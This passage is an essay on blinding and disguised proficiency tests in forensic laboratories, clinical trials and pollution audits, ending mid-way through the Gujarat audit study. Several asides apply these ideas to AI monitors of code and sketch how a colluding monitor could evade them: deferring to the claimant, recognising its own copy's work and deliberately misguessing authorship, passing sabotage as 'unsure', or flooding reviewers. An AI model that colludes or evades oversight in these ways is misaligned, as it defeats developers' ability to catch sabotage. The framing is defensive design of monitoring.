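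Scurich and Albright accept that these were real errors but put more of the blame on the test and on the profession's methods. They point out that the bullets varied from one test kit to another, even when the same gun had fired them. One committee member bought two kits and judged that only one had clear enough marks for a definite answer. The company also accepted both "exclusion" and "inconclusive" as correct, although the bullets had come from a different gun. Scurich and Albright think that proficiency tests are usually too easy to reveal much about an examiner's skill, and that examiners come to expect at least one match.

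Both explanations include the examiners' expectations. AFTE's report describes participants as "assuming an identification had to be present", and Scurich and Albright quote this as evidence of how a test can suggest its own answer. To find out how many errors this assumption caused, the company would have had to tell a random half of the examiners that there might be no match. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the 19% was due to expectation and how much to bullets that were hard to tell apart.

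The figure is not an error rate for casework either. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers, with estimated false identification rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. Scurich and Albright consider studies of this kind unreliable, but acknowledge that error rates depend on the difficulty of the items and that nobody has shown that the 2023 test was as difficult as ordinary casework.

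One of the examiners who made a false identification had asked a qualified colleague in the same laboratory to verify it. The colleague knew the conclusion and agreed "without any further discussion". This case shows that a laboratory can describe a check as independent when the verifier already knows the answer. We can't tell from one case how often verifiers approve mistakes this way, or whether a blind verifier would have noticed this one.

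In an error that came to light in 2024, three examiners at Rhode Island's state crime laboratory declared a match between cartridge cases with different class characteristics, which the same gun could not have fired. One of them had examined the evidence twice. Scurich blames the power of expectation and the fact that the later examiners knew the original conclusion. This is plausible, but Scurich and Albright also cite the case as an example of examiners who did not understand class characteristics. If all three had the same gap in their training, they could have made the same mistake under blind conditions.

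### Examining the evidence before seeing the suspect's sample

Examiners sometimes object that they can't work without context, and they are partly right, because they have to look at both the crime-scene print and the suspect's print to compare them. But seeing the suspect's print can itself bias examiners, who may start to find its features in a blurred crime-scene print.

The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's mistake in the Mayfield case involved this kind of circular reasoning. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that, partly in response, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

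Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. It delays the information that could bias the examiner instead of withholding it altogether:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone, records its features and notes how certain each judgement is.
2. The laboratory then reveals the suspect's sample, and the examiner compares the two.
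3. The examiner may revise the original record, but only within set limits, and has to document every change.

An earlier version of the procedure allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues argue that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but does not prevent it. They don't want to forbid all changes, though, because the suspect's sample may draw attention to a genuine oversight.

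Dror and colleagues suggest several ways to allow some revisions while restricting others. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features to their record but not delete any. The limits could also depend on the examiner's initial confidence, so that an examiner could revise a feature marked as doubtful fairly freely, but a change to one marked as certain would require a blind review by a colleague or be prohibited. They cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a false identification had substantially revised the original analysis after seeing the suspect's print.

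Sequential unmasking resembles a commitment, but the examiner commits only to a description of the evidence, not to a verdict. An examiner who then sees the suspect's print still knows whose it is and may still expect a match. The procedure also doesn't hide the original examiner's conclusion from a verifier, so a laboratory would need blind verification as well. A developer could similarly have an AI monitor list the flaws it finds in a program before it reads the claimant's account of the work.

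Dror and colleagues proposed their procedure in a letter. They argued for it but reported no experiment on whether it reduces errors. Scurich's article reports that some European laboratories use the procedure but that it has not become common in the United States. An expanded version covers other kinds of information and, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains, orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A forensic pathologist, for instance, would examine the body before reading about the case. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026), it is unclear how investigators could apply this at a crime scene.

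### Hiding the suspect's sample among fillers

The filler-control method hides which sample belongs to the suspect, so an examiner who expects the suspect to be guilty doesn't know which print to favour. As in a police line-up, the examiner receives the crime-scene print together with the suspect's print and several "fillers" from people known to be innocent. If the examiner declares a match to a filler, the laboratory immediately knows this is a mistake, even though nobody knows the truth about the suspect.

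Each filler is therefore a planted test inside a real case. With three fillers, an examiner who picks a print at random will choose a filler three times out of four, so the method is useful against fabrication as well as deference, as long as nothing about the prints reveals which one is the suspect's.

Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested the filler-control method on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. Participants watched a short training video and judged eight crime-scene prints. Some compared each print with only a suspect's print, while others also compared it with three fillers that a fingerprint database had selected as similar. The suspect's print matched the crime-scene print in half of the trials. Whenever participants chose a filler, they saw a message saying that it belonged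 to an innocent person.

| Participants and method | Suspect's print chosen when it matched | Suspect's print chosen when it did not match | "No match" reported when the suspect's print did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, suspect's print only | 67.7% | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| Undergraduates, with fillers | 38.5% | 13.2% | 26.7% |
| Forensic science students, suspect's print only | 66.5% | 29.9% | 70.1% |
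| Forensic science students, with fillers | 44.9% | 9.7% | 37.2% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects by attracting most of the false matches. When the suspect's print did not match, 60% of the undergraduates' answers and 53% of the forensic students' answers were matches to fillers. But fillers also drew many answers away from suspects whose prints did match. Rath and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods in how well a declared match to the suspect separated true matches from false ones.

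Declared matches to the suspect were nevertheless somewhat more trustworthy with fillers. Since half of the suspects' prints matched, about 74% of the undergraduates' declared matches to a suspect were correct with fillers, compared with 65% without. For the forensic students, the figures were 82% and 69%. This can happen without a clear gain in discrimination, because people who declare fewer matches can be right more often when they do, even if they are no better at comparing prints. "No match" reports became less informative in both experiments, which hurts innocent suspects who need evidence to clear them.

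Participants who saw fillers were more overconfident than those who saw only the suspect's print, although supporters of the method had also hoped that immediate feedback would cure overconfidence. With fillers, average confidence in a declared match exceeded accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments. Without them, the gap was less than one point among undergraduates, and forensic students were slightly underconfident. Rath and colleagues suggest that the fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks.

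Experienced examiners might do better. Nearly half of the forensic science students had no training in fingerprint analysis, and participants, unlike professionals, could not answer "inconclusive". More importantly, Rath and colleagues did not give anyone a misleading story about the suspect. Their experiments therefore measure the drawbacks of fillers when there is little bias to remove, and provide little evidence of how well fillers prevent bias.

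Rath and colleagues see more promise in a proposal by Guyll and Madon that would keep the comparisons simple. An intermediary would give the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the real case and one mock pair whose correct answer the intermediary knows. The examiner would judge both without knowing which was real. Nobody has tested this yet. It would double the number of comparisons, and the mock pair, like any planted test, would have to look like real work.

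## Clinical trials that compared blinded and unblinded assessors

Crime laboratories have produced only a few studies of blind verification, but medical researchers have compared blinded with unblinded assessors in dozens of clinical trials. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual care. Blinding prevents people from knowing which treatment a patient received.

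Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, distinguish three groups that researchers can blind:

- Patients, who may behave differently or report feeling better if they know they received the new treatment.
- Healthcare providers, who may give one group of patients extra care.
- Outcome assessors, who judge how patients have fared, for example by inspecting a wound or reading an X-ray.

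The label "double-blind" does not reliably indicate which of these groups the researchers blinded.

The outcome assessor is the closest match to a checker, because both judge the result of someone else's work. The match isn't exact, because an unblinded assessor knows which treatment the patient received, which suggests a result but doesn't specify one. A firearms verifier who has read a colleague's conclusion has a much more definite answer to defer to.

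Researchers also try to hide the next treatment assignment from whoever enrols the patients, a precaution called allocation concealment. A doctor who knew the next patient would receive the new treatment might save that place for a healthier patient. Allocation concealment keeps the two groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't stop an assessor from favouring one group later, and a trial can use it without blinding anyone.

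### Trials in which both kinds of assessor judged the same patients

Some trials have used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), analysed 21 of these trials, which had 4,391 patients and yes/no outcomes. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

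The review compares the assessors by a ratio of odds ratios, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 100 patients receive a new wound dressing and 100 receive the usual one:

| Assessor | New dressing | Usual dressing | Odds ratio for an unhealed wound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 unhealed, 60 healed | 50 unhealed, 50 healed | (40/60) ÷ (50/50) = 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 unhealed, 70 healed | 50 unhealed, 50 healed | (30/70) ÷ (50/50) = 0.43 |

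An odds ratio below 1 means the new dressing did better. Dividing the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's gives 0.43/0.67, or 0.64. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the treatment looked better to the assessor who knew which patients had received it.

The average in the 21 trials was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe this as a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio. The apparent benefit can grow by a different percentage, as in the invented trial, where the gap in healing rates doubles from 10 percentage points to 20.

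The confidence interval is wide, and the ratios in individual trials ran from 0.02 to 14.4. In 15 of the 21 trials, the ratio was below 1. The bias probably favoured the older treatment in one trial, which compared a new oral drug for an eye infection with an intravenous form of the same substance. The unblinded assessors in that trial were much less favourable to the oral drug. If the reviewers had reversed the direction of bias for this trial, the average ratio would have been 0.57. Assessors seem to favour the treatment they expect to work, which isn't always the new one.

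A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), combined 16 trials (2,854 patients) that measured outcomes on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the average effect by 68%, although the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%. The exaggeration was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients' scores vary. Several trials appear in both reviews, so their results are not fully independent.

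Salazar and colleagues updated this work in 2025 in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. They found 66 trials with 9,451 patients and could calculate the ratio directly for 43 of them, with 7,055 patients. The average ratio was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.92), and adding estimates for the other 23 trials made little difference. The exaggeration was larger in trials of non-drug treatments (0.62) and in industry-funded trials (0.57).

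The two assessors sometimes differed in more than their knowledge of the treatment. In one trial of a treatment for facial folds, the unblinded clinician inspected patients in person while three blinded evaluators looked at photographs. Every trial in the 2012 review had at least one such possible complication, such as a delay between the two assessments. Even if a blinded assessment favours neither group, random mistakes blur the difference between them, so a less accurate blinded assessment would make the treatment look weaker and the unblinded assessor look biased. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that these complications affected their result, but they had too few trials to rule it out.

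The reviewers attribute the bias to assessors' conscious or unconscious hopes and expectations. Some of the unblinded assessors were clinicians judging their own treatments, so they may well have wanted a good result. But wanting a treatment to work is different from agreeing to conceal its failure, so these trials provide little evidence about how a colluding checker would behave.

### High agreement with a large bias

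In the 12 trials with suitable data from the 2012 review, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, which seems fairly high for such uncertain judgements. The results were still biased, though reclassifying a median of only 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed the bias.

The invented trial shows how this can happen. The unblinded assessor called ten more wounds healed in the group with the new dressing, which is 5% of the 200 patients. Suppose the two assessors also disagreed about 34 other patients, in ways that cancelled out within each group. They would then agree on 156 patients, or 78%, and the ratio would still be 0.64. The ten one-sided disagreements would produce all of the bias, and a reader could not detect it from the agreement rate.

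Researchers often cite a multiple sclerosis trial by Noseworthy and colleagues because one treatment had a significant effect only according to the unblinded neurologists. In the 2012 review's analysis of this trial, the ratio was 0.81, and reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have brought it to 1. Because this difference depends on so few patients, the trial alone is weak evidence of bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues add that the finding was inconsistent over time and appeared for only one of the two treatments.

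In the combined figures, unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors among patients who received the experimental treatment, and 18% fewer among the other patients. Unblinded assessors were therefore lenient towards all patients, but more so towards those who received the experimental treatment, and only that difference distorted the comparison between treatments.

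A developer testing whether an AI monitor defers to the claimant could make the same mistake by looking only at agreement rates. Suppose one copy of the monitor reads the claimant's summary, another does not, and their verdicts match on 97% of programs. If most programs are obviously fine, the remaining 3% may include nearly all the doubtful ones. The developer needs to count how often the summary changed the verdict from "flawed" to "fine" and how often it did the reverse.

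### MetaBLIND's comparison of different trials

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so researchers have also compared trials that blinded people with trials that did not. The most careful of these comparisons is MetaBLIND, a 2020 study by Moustgaard and colleagues.

The researchers started from 1,042 reviews in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. Many of these contain meta-analyses, which combine trials of the same question. The researchers found 142 meta-analyses that included both blinded and unblinded trials, with 1,153 trials in total. They compared blinded with unblinded trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences. When a publication left it unclear who was blind to the treatment, they often wrote to the trial's investigators.

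The main results use the same ratio as before, so a figure below 1 would mean that unblinded trials reported larger benefits:

| Group whose blinding differed | Outcome | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 132 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Judged by blinded assessors | 95 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare providers | Dependent on providers' decisions, such as readmission to hospital | 173 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
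| Healthcare providers | Reported by blinded patients or assessors | 91 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Outcome assessors | Dependent on the assessor's judgement | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of these results shows a clear average effect of blinding. A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model, and most of the intervals here are too wide to rule out a substantial effect. The one for patient-reported outcomes ranges from a large exaggeration to a large understatement. The result for assessors is more precise, and makes an average exaggeration of 36% in these trials very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one of 10%.

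The estimates ran slightly against the expectation that outcomes needing more judgement would show more bias. The ratio was 0.94 for outcomes with low subjectivity, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high, with wide intervals that overlapped heavily. The studies of assessors who judged the same patients didn't find a significant relationship between bias and subjectivity either, though they included no clearly objective outcomes such as deaths.

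Moustgaard and colleagues write that their results surprised them. They recommend repeating the study and meanwhile continuing to use blinding in trials.

Like MetaBLIND, two other analyses found ratios close to 1. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) combined four earlier comparisons between trials and found a ratio of 1.01 for assessor blinding, though it mixed objective and subjective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* examined reports of side effects in 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.07. For side effects that required judgement, the ratio was 1.01.

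However, in a broader review, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues combined 12 studies that compared different trials with yes/no outcomes and found a ratio of 0.82 for assessor blinding, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.96. They had low confidence in this figure because the studies seldom accounted for allocation concealment. The only adjusted estimate they found, from MetaBLIND's set of 397 trials, was 1.04. The 0.82 may therefore partly reflect other weaknesses of unblinded trials.

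### Why the two designs can disagree

When two assessors judge the same patients, the treatment and quality of care are the same for both, but patients, treatment and care can all differ between trials. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors also had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data.

Those particular differences can't easily explain why MetaBLIND found no effect of blinding. Trials with poor methods tend to exaggerate benefits, so they should have made the bias from a lack of blinding look larger than it was. Adjusting separately for allocation concealment and missing data hardly changed the results.

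Another difference between the blinded and unblinded trials could have hidden a real effect of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions, with a wide range of patients who don't always follow instructions, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. If biased assessors then exaggerated those benefits, the results could look much like those of blinded trials run under ideal conditions.

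Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded would also push the ratio towards 1. A publication may describe assessors as blind when patients had told them which treatment they received, and an assessor in a trial classified as unblinded may never have looked up the assignment. MetaBLIND also left out subjects in which researchers considered blinding so important that every trial used it, because it needed both blinded and unblinded trials of the same question.

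The trials that used both kinds of assessor on the same patients may also be unrepresentative, because using two sets of assessors takes extra work and researchers may be more willing to do it when they already suspect bias. In ten of the 21 trials in the 2012 review, researchers used the blinded assessments to check the unblinded ones, or used the unblinded ones as a backup. The 36% estimate of the average bias is also uncertain. Pitre and colleagues combined three studies of this design, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86, which is a considerably smaller exaggeration.

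The disagreement may be smaller than the headline figures make it look. A ratio of about 0.9 falls within the intervals from MetaBLIND (for assessors), the 2012 review, and Salazar and colleagues, so an average exaggeration of around 10% would be compatible with all three, although they cover different kinds of trial.

Comparisons within trials are more useful to someone choosing a checker because they show more directly how knowing the treatment affects a judgement. MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that the effect is large everywhere. An average also combines neutral assessors with strongly biased ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect considerably more bias among assessors who lean towards a result, and advise against using their average to correct individual trials. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* similarly warns that no statistical method can reliably remove such bias afterwards.

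### When the treatment gives itself away

Blinding an assessor is often possible even when everyone else knows the treatment, but many trials don't do it. The 2013 review cites a finding that 90% of trials in orthopaedic traumatology used unblinded assessors. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, found that blinded assessment was uncommon even among trials in four leading medical journals.

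Assessors who are supposed to be blind can also see signs of which treatment a patient received. In some trials of bone repair, X-rays showed ceramic material that only the experimental group had received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which this had clearly happened, so their figures come from trials in which blinding mostly worked. Researchers can sometimes remove such signs. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study in which Karanicolas and colleagues digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and surgeons could still rate the quality of the repair reliably.

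Clues from patients are harder to remove. Someone who has taken a psychedelic drug often realises it was not a placebo, and may describe the experience to the assessor. Patients who have had talking therapy always know they had it, and may use an expression they learned there. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 trials of psychological treatments from leading psychiatry journals. The published reports described the assessors as blind in 44 trials, but only 27 reports explained how the researchers kept the assessors blind.

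The most common precaution was to limit what patients might reveal, usually by asking them not to mention their treatment. Sixteen trials did this. Eleven trials had a plan for replacing an assessor who learned a patient's treatment. In two trials, researchers recorded the assessments so that a new assessor could judge a version with the revealing details removed.

Twelve trials monitored whether blinding failed, in some cases by asking assessors to guess each patient's treatment. The *Study Protocol* for a trial of Jintiange capsules for slipped discs in the lower back describes a typical test. At the end of the trial, the researchers will compare the assessors' share of correct guesses with the 50% expected by chance. With 100 patients, 61 or more correct guesses would be unlikely by chance alone.

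But O'Keeffe explains that such tests are controversial, because an assessor may guess correctly without learning anything about the assignment. Suppose 70% of treated patients recover and 40% of the others do. An assessor who guesses "treated" for everyone who recovered and "untreated" for everyone else will guess correctly for 70% of the treated patients and 60% of the others. With 50 patients in each group, that makes 65 correct guesses out of 100, so the blinding would appear to have failed even though nobody revealed the assignments.

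A correct guess of this kind is less worrying than a leak. A guess made after the assessor has decided that a patient recovered can't have influenced that decision, but an assessor who learns the treatment beforehand can count a borderline case as a recovery. Researchers could ask for guesses before the treatment has had time to work, but would then miss anything that patients revealed later.

Blinding also limits a dishonest assessor who wants the new treatment to succeed. An assessor who has no idea which patients received it can only report false recoveries at random, which helps both groups about equally. If the treatment assignments leak, the assessor can favour the patients who received the new treatment. A developer could similarly hide from an AI monitor which model wrote a program, so that the monitor can't selectively protect one model's work. The developer could check whether the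 author was successfully hidden by asking the monitor to guess, but a colluding monitor might recognise the work of a copy of itself and deliberately guess wrong.

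## Planted tests and surprise rechecks in working laboratories and audits

To plant a test, a crime laboratory has to invent a case, with a suspect, a police officer, paperwork and physical evidence, and get it past people who handle real cases every day, whereas clinical researchers who blind an assessor have to hide only the patient's treatment. According to *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020), only 10% of forensic laboratories used disguised tests in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002. Most of the activity was in federal laboratories, where the share was 39%.

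The Houston Forensic Science Center, whose blind verifications came up earlier, began planting tests in September 2015. Mejia and colleagues did not know of a more robust programme outside the federal laboratories.

### How Houston makes a mock case

The laboratory's quality division prepares the cases. It is separate from the sections that examine evidence and reports directly to the executives. As Hundl and colleagues describe the process, a staff member obtains a case number from the Houston police records system, takes a name and date of birth from a website that generates fake identities, and picks a street address from an online map. The evidence depends on the section:

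- For toxicology, the division buys tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the supplier's label and packs them in the same kits that the police use for suspected drunk drivers.
- For seized drugs, it mostly uses real drugs that the police were about to destroy, which a supervisor analyses first.
- For fingerprints, staff volunteers leave their own prints. The local fingerprint database holds five sets of staff prints under false names. The mock crimes are always burglaries, car thefts and the like, because prints from violent crimes also go to the state and federal databases, which list the volunteers under their real names.
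- For firearms, the section's managers fire bullets from guns that the police plan to destroy or from the laboratory's own collection.

The staff member then enters the case in the police evidence system and takes the item to the police property room, where real evidence also starts. For most items, an officer has to request the analysis, and the analyst can see the officer's name. Several officers therefore let the quality division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer each time, so that the officer recognises the case if an analyst phones with a question. This would be harder if analysts routinely dealt with the police directly. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* treats Houston's case managers, who stand between the analysts and the people requesting tests, as a precondition for the programme.

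Since 2017, the laboratory's software has been able to hide the planted cases from everyone outside the quality division. In practice, a few managers often know which cases are planted. The firearms managers make the planted evidence, and the fingerprint managers usually assign the comparisons themselves so that no examiner keeps seeing the same false name.

By 2018, each section's monthly target for planted cases was 5% of the average number of cases it had completed per month in the previous year. That meant 30 in seized drugs, 14 in toxicology and one in firearms. Materials cost little except in toxicology, where they came to about $29,000 in 2018. Hundl and colleagues conclude that a programme of this size needs at least two full-time staff.

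The programme is still running, though on a smaller scale in some sections. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) gives monthly goals of 12 cases in toxicology and 7 in seized drugs. The quality division met both goals in March and April 2026.

### What gave the planted cases away

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the quality division submitted 973 cases, and the sections completed 901 of them. Analysts reported 51 as tests. The 901 include 40 blind verifications, which the examiners knew about, so 861 is a better basis for judging how well the disguise worked. The rate of discovery was then about 6%, and it varied between sections:

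| Section | Planted cases completed | Reported as tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital devices, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the clues had little to do with the science. Some toxicology forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing more messily or with their non-dominant hand. Several kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together and ended up in the same batch. Two drug analysts who sat near each other received portions of the same sample, noticed that their readings were almost identical and realized they were being tested. Supervisors now give portions of the same test sample to analysts who sit apart.

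Other clues came from the evidence itself. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's collection, and another thought the bullets looked too clean. A third correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using it would put their hands. Mejia and colleagues add that examiners know which drugs are common in which neighbourhoods and which officers make only large seizures, so an invented case has to fit those patterns too. Real evidence is also hard to imitate because so much of it is, in the words of the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, "decayed, smelly, sticky, foul and unusual" (quoted in Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023, *Science, evidence, law, and justice*).

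These figures count only the discoveries that analysts reported. The laboratory encourages reporting by giving a Starbucks gift card to anyone who correctly spots a test and charging $1 for a wrong guess. If the card were worth $10, guessing would make money on average whenever the chance of a test was better than 1 in 11. When about one case in 20 is planted, a blind guess would lose money, but a clue only twice as common in planted cases as in real ones would make a guess worthwhile. An honest analyst therefore has a reason to report even weak suspicions, which helps the quality division improve its disguises.

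An analyst who invents results and recognizes a planted case would do better to analyze it properly and say nothing. The 51 reports are therefore a minimum, and they leave out the analysts it is most important to fool. The count also leaves out wrong guesses. If analysts had also labeled hundreds of real cases as tests, their 51 correct guesses would reflect luck more than skill.

All 901 completed cases were satisfactory. With no errors in 861 cases, the error rate on work of this kind is probably below about 0.35%, but this mostly reflects toxicology and seized drugs. The 25 firearms cases had no errors, but that is compatible with an error rate as high as 11%. "Satisfactory" is a fairly generous standard in some sections. Fingerprint processing passed even if no prints appeared, as long as the analyst used the right technique, because a touched object may not yield a print.

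The programme did find weaknesses in procedures. In one planted case, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages from a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work and went ahead with the drug analysis, after which the fingerprint work could no longer be done. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases. The quality division also made mistakes. It once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

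### Staying safe with an inconclusive answer

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) followed the programme until June 2021, by which time 11 firearms examiners had completed 51 planted cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they called 225 comparisons inconclusive, although the items in each had come either from the same gun or from different ones. The paper gives this as 40.3% of comparisons, a total that includes 29 items unsuitable for comparison. Without those items, it is 42.5%.

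| Items compared | True answer | Comparisons | Correct definite answer | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases | Same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 (5%) |
| Cartridge cases | Different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 (66%) |
| Bullets | Same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 (57%) |
| Bullets | Different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 (82%) |

The examiners were good at recognising cartridge cases from the same gun, but they seldom ruled a gun out. All 13 correct exclusions for bullets relied on class characteristics, such as the number of grooves in the barrel, and the examiners never excluded a gun based on the finer marks on a bullet. This matters to an innocent suspect whose gun is the same model as the murder weapon, because the two guns share class characteristics.

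Neuman and colleagues have some good reasons for not counting inconclusive answers as errors. Bullets are often too damaged to compare, and an examiner who had to choose between "same" and "different" would sometimes be guessing. The laboratory also made many of the planted cases difficult on purpose, such as by using Glock pistols, which leave poor marks on bullets. The rate in ordinary casework may therefore be lower. In twelve bullet comparisons, the laboratory itself lost track of the right answer because someone had forgotten to mark the bullets in invisible ink or the ink had rubbed off, and even the section's manager could not tell which gun had fired them.

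But the scoring rule gives examiners an incentive to avoid definite answers. A correct definite answer and a defensible inconclusive one are both satisfactory, while a wrong definite answer is a failure. An examiner who cares only about passing should therefore answer "inconclusive" whenever in doubt. A second examiner has to agree and a manager reviews the result, which limits this strategy but doesn't remove the incentive.

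An organiser could deduct points for inconclusive answers. If a wrong answer loses ten points and an inconclusive one loses one, giving a definite answer has the better expected score whenever the chance of being wrong is below 10%. Too large a deduction for inconclusive answers would encourage guessing, which some examiners in the 2023 firearms test admitted to. The organiser could also compare the share of inconclusive answers in planted and real cases, if the two are about equally difficult.

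With an AI monitor, the danger depends on what the developer does when the monitor answers "unsure". If the developer lets programs marked "unsure" run, a colluding monitor can let sabotage through without giving a wrong verdict. If those programs go to a person for review, the monitor can't let sabotage through that way, but it can swamp the reviewer by marking harmless programs "unsure".

Some evidence suggests that examiners answer "inconclusive" more often when they recognise a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 re-analysis of the Houston data by Nicholas Scurich, working with Stout and others, which found that examiners who realised a case was planted were 43.5% more likely to give that answer. Scurich regards this as direct proof that people behave differently when they know they are being tested.

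However, the figure depends on only three of the 11 examiners, because the others had not spotted a test. The clue that revealed a test may also have made the case harder to judge. An unusually old gun, for instance, might look suspicious and leave poor marks. Critics told Undark that the data do not support firm conclusions, and the journal that published the re-analysis has begun investigating concerns about it. Stout thinks something different does seem to happen when examiners know they are being tested, but he doubts that results from one laboratory will apply to all of the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the United States.

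### The same samples, declared and disguised

Researchers can measure more directly how knowing about a test affects laboratories by sending them similar samples both openly, as tests, and disguised as routine work. They did this with drug-testing laboratories in the 1970s. In a 1977 national study that Hundl and colleagues describe, laboratories missed more drugs and reported more false positives on the disguised samples. Mejia and colleagues summarise two comparisons from that decade, with 24 and 10 laboratories. In both, the laboratories missed more drugs when they did not know about the test. False positives were more common on disguised samples in the larger study but less common in the smaller one.

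Medical laboratories showed a similar pattern. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes surveys in which the US Centers for Disease Control sent disguised samples through the normal channels for patients' specimens. It concluded that a laboratory could do well on tests sent by post without doing good routine work. A 2001 comparison of blood-lead tests at two large state laboratories again found more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones, and the researchers suspected that the laboratories were taking special care over the declared samples.

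Special care is probably part of the explanation, but a disguised sample also goes through more handling. Someone has to collect, label, transport and record it, and it can deteriorate or get mixed up along the way. A declared sample usually skips most of these steps, so some of the extra errors may have happened before the analyst touched the disguised sample. Where an error happened hardly matters to a patient or a defendant, because real samples go through the same steps, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the checker is slacking.

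The drug laboratories looked more accurate on declared tests, while Houston's firearms examiners apparently became more reluctant to give an answer when they recognised a test. Both changes reduced the risk of failing. A checker that recognises a test is therefore likely to look better than it is, but the organiser has to look at how the test is scored to predict how the checker's behaviour will change.

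### Have planted tests exposed invented results?

Mejia and colleagues call disguised tests one of the few ways to reveal misconduct. They point out that an examiner who deliberately breaks the rules may make the work look normal, so a colleague reviewing the paperwork may see nothing wrong. The argument is sensible, but Houston's published results contain no example of a planted case that exposed an invented result, so either nobody there was inventing results or the tests missed it.

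Planted tests could easily miss an analyst who invents results only occasionally. When one case in 20 is planted, an analyst who invents every result will probably encounter a planted case within a few weeks or months. An analyst who invents one result in 100 has only a 39% chance of inventing one for a planted case over 1,000 cases. If half of the invented results happen to be right, the chance of a visible error falls to 22%. In seized-drug testing, more than half might be right, because an experienced analyst can often guess what a bag contains.

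Shortcuts that don't change the answer are even harder to catch. In September 2026, a court sentenced a former Colorado state analyst to 10 years in prison (Miller, 2026, *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA*). *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (Associated Press, 2026) describes accusations of cutting corners and ignoring testing protocols. If an analyst skips a required repeat test, a planted sample will usually still come back with the right answer, so the laboratory would have to inspect the raw data as well as the conclusion.

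### The Gujarat audit experiment

The clearest evidence that independent checks can expose large-scale false reporting comes from a study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The environmental regulator there required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could lose the client to a competitor, so both the plant and the auditor had a reason to keep the reported readings low.

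Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system over two years. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and chose at random which plants would join the reformed system and which would continue as before. The reform had four parts:

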